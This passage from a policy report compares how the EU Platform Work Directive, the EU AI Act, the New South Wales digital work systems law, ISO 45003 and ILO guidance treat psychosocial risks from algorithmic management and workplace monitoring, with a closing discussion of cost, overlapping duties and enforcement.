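| New South Wales digital work systems law | Passed in February 2026; mostly not in force | Workload, metrics, surveillance, discrimination | Consultation under existing law; inspection by union officials | The business must remove or reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable |
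| ISO 45003 | Voluntary | Job control, workload, pace and others | Recommended | Change recommended |
| ILO working paper | Advice to policymakers | Surveillance, autonomy, data collection | Recommended | No duty |

### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies to companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise work through an app. They must evaluate the risks that automated monitoring and decision systems pose to workers' health, including psychosocial risks. They must also check whether their safeguards are adequate and introduce preventive measures, so a platform that found its delivery deadlines were exhausting couriers would have to act on the finding. The directive also forbids companies from using automated monitoring and decision systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers.

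These health duties cover only people with an employment relationship, so a genuinely self-employed courier has no claim to them, even if she uses the same app and meets the same deadlines as an employee. The directive therefore also presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and the European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five as contractors (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

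Other provisions directly specify parts of the design. Only a person may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker, and the staff who oversee the system must have the authority to override its decisions. The courier can't override a decision but can ask for an explanation and a review. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas in which nearly a third of platform workers said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing.

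Platforms must also evaluate, with workers' representatives, how automated decisions affect people at least every two years. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, platforms must take steps such as changing the system or no longer using it. This process is close to the HSE's cycle, but the directive does not require platforms to measure well-being before and after the change.

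The directive bans the processing of data on workers' emotional or psychological state (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). The ban concerns automated monitoring and decision systems, so a platform could not feed a courier's answers to the WHO-5 well-being questionnaire into the software that assigns her orders. It could still commission an anonymous survey and keep the answers out of that software, which would probably also lead couriers to answer more honestly.

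Directives take effect mainly through national laws, and most governments are late. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026. Haász reports that about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the requirements. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. The Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that don't act, as it fined Germany €34 million over a late law on whistle-blowers.

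Workers can sometimes rely on older laws in the meantime. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders by cutting their access to shifts if they had missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. The court traced the harm to a rule in the software without needing a well-being score, but exhaustion could rarely be traced this way.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems more like products than like working conditions. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are used for recruitment, promotion or dismissal, to monitor or evaluate workers, or to allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. Developers must manage the risks these systems pose to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the systems' lives. They must also design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard or override their output.

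Employers must assign oversight of the system to competent people, monitor how it runs, and tell affected workers and their representatives before using it. An employer with reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Karimova objects that the Act treats employers as "deployers" in a supply chain and gives workers little part in decisions.

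The Act would apply only partly to the call centre. A tool that matches callers to agents based on the agents' past behaviour would probably be high-risk. A tool that gives the next call to whoever is free might not be, though it could remove the same pause. A chatbot that drafts a lawyer's letters is not on the employment list, so the Act's high-risk duties would not cover many of the office tools in the surveys and experiments. Employers would still have to assess the effects of these tools under general safety law.

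The main employment rules are also delayed. The Act's high-risk obligations were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission announced a postponement to December 2027.

The EU has banned AI that infers workers' emotions since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines interpret these exceptions narrowly, so employers may not use AI to look for burnout in workers' faces or voices on safety grounds. Employers therefore cannot replace the yearly questionnaire with such a tool and will have to keep asking workers how they are.

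### New South Wales

New South Wales was the first Australian state to specifically regulate the safety risks of workplace AI, according to the law firm Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws*. The state's law defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". Businesses must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their use of these systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* describes another duty, which covers systems that allocate work.

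The version that left the lower house, NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), lists four risks that a business must consider when a system allocates work:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for tracking performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination

The first three are close to what questionnaires on algorithmic management measure, and an employer could use the scores as part of its assessment. But the law doesn't define "excessive", and no scale has a validated threshold for it. The call-centre company would have to consider whether connecting calls immediately creates an unreasonable workload. It could conclude in good faith that it doesn't, especially if the agents handle no more calls than before and have lost only the choice of when to start.

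Under the law's most unusual provision, union officials with an entry permit who suspect a breach of safety law can require the business to help them inspect the software. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. In the call centre, an official could ask to see the setting for the wait between calls, which no questionnaire records. The official would still need the agents' accounts to know that the setting matters.

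By June 2026, the only provisions of the law in force were those for writing guidelines on union access. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* sets out three rounds of consultation. The rest of the law can start no sooner than a month after the agency publishes the final guidelines.

### Guidance from ISO and the ILO

ISO 45003, published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2021, is a voluntary guide to managing psychosocial risks. It advises employers to look at factors such as job control, workload, working hours, support and the handling of change. Its examples include machine pacing, which describes what happened to the call-centre agents better than most items about AI do. It recommends involving workers, acting on the risks and reviewing the results.

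Karimova cites a criticism by Cefaliello and colleagues that ISO 45003 and the EU's 1989 directive assume employers can deal with all risks at the design stage, whereas some risks of AI emerge only in use. For example, a scheduling system might assign shifts fairly for months and then start giving the worst ones to the same people. The criticism is a fair warning, but it goes too far, because the directive requires employers to adjust their measures as circumstances change and ISO 45003 recommends continual review.

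Karimova adds a list that matches established psychosocial hazards with the ways AI could create them. Under workload, for example, she lists automated management that sets more tasks for fewer hours, and under job control, the loss of decisions to the system. An employer could use this list in the discussion step to raise causes that staff might not think of. She argues that surveillance, lost autonomy and excessive data collection need more attention than they get under the old categories.

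Some of her evidence comes from a US survey of 1,273 workers. Among those who said their employer constantly monitored their productivity electronically, 46% agreed that they worked too fast, compared with 15% of those not monitored this way. Constant monitoring may push people to hurry, but employers may also monitor fast jobs more, such as those in warehouses, so the gap cannot show how much slower people would work if the monitoring stopped. Altiorem's *AI-driven intrusive surveillance and loss of autonomy at work linked to psychosocial* repeats the ILO's estimate of about 840,000 deaths a year linked to psychosocial risks, but that estimate covers work in general and does not isolate the part due to AI.

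Karimova also describes national rules that settle a design question instead of leaving it to a risk assessment. Switzerland prohibits systems that monitor employees' behaviour, and requires that monitoring for other purposes not harm their health. In Bulgaria, an employer that manages remote work by algorithm must have a person check a decision if the worker asks in writing. Such rules are easier to enforce than a duty to avoid "excessive" surveillance, because an inspector only needs to check whether the system or the review exists. But they may ban something harmless or miss a new kind of harm.

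In 2026 the ILO's member states also adopted the first international convention on platform work. It binds only countries that ratify it.

### Cost, overlap and enforcement

The newer laws impose costs on employers and may repeat duties they already had. The law firm Lander & Rogers warns that businesses in New South Wales may have to change their IT, purchasing and record-keeping to give union officials access. A system that operates in several jurisdictions may also hold data covered by different privacy laws. *New Digital Work Systems Laws* (Greenwood, 2026), an article for the employers' body Business NSW, lists both a wider general duty and a new duty specific to digital systems among the changes.

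SafeWork NSW, the regulator, says that the general duty on digital systems clarifies one that businesses already had, and that union officials could already inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach. The new part of the law is the right to assistance, which may be useful because an official is unlikely to learn much from just looking at a scheduling algorithm.

A European delivery platform may have to record much of the same information several times. It could need a general risk assessment, a separate one for its automated systems, an evaluation every two years of the decisions those systems make, and a data protection assessment, with the AI Act's duties to follow. A single dated record of what the system monitors and decides, who can override it and what has changed could serve for all of them. It would also give researchers the measure of exposure that most surveys lack.

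Unions argue that duties achieve little unless they are enforced. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) told a parliamentary inquiry that workers have little control over how AI enters their jobs, and asked for a regulator with enforcement powers (Sugue, 2026, *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry*). The ACTU also wants unions to have the right to take employers to court when a regulator is unable or unwilling to prosecute (ACTU, 2026, *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks*). In the same release, it welcomes a national review that recommends a strategy on surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and workers' loss of control. In Europe, unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

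The law firm Holding Redlich expects enforcement in New South Wales to begin with education and notices requiring employers to carry out an assessment. SafeWork NSW has promised about 20 specialist psychosocial inspectors for a state with more than four million workers, and their work will include digital systems. With so few inspectors, most employers will decide for themselves whether their assessment is good enough, and an employer with only a survey score may never have to explain which part of its system produced that score.
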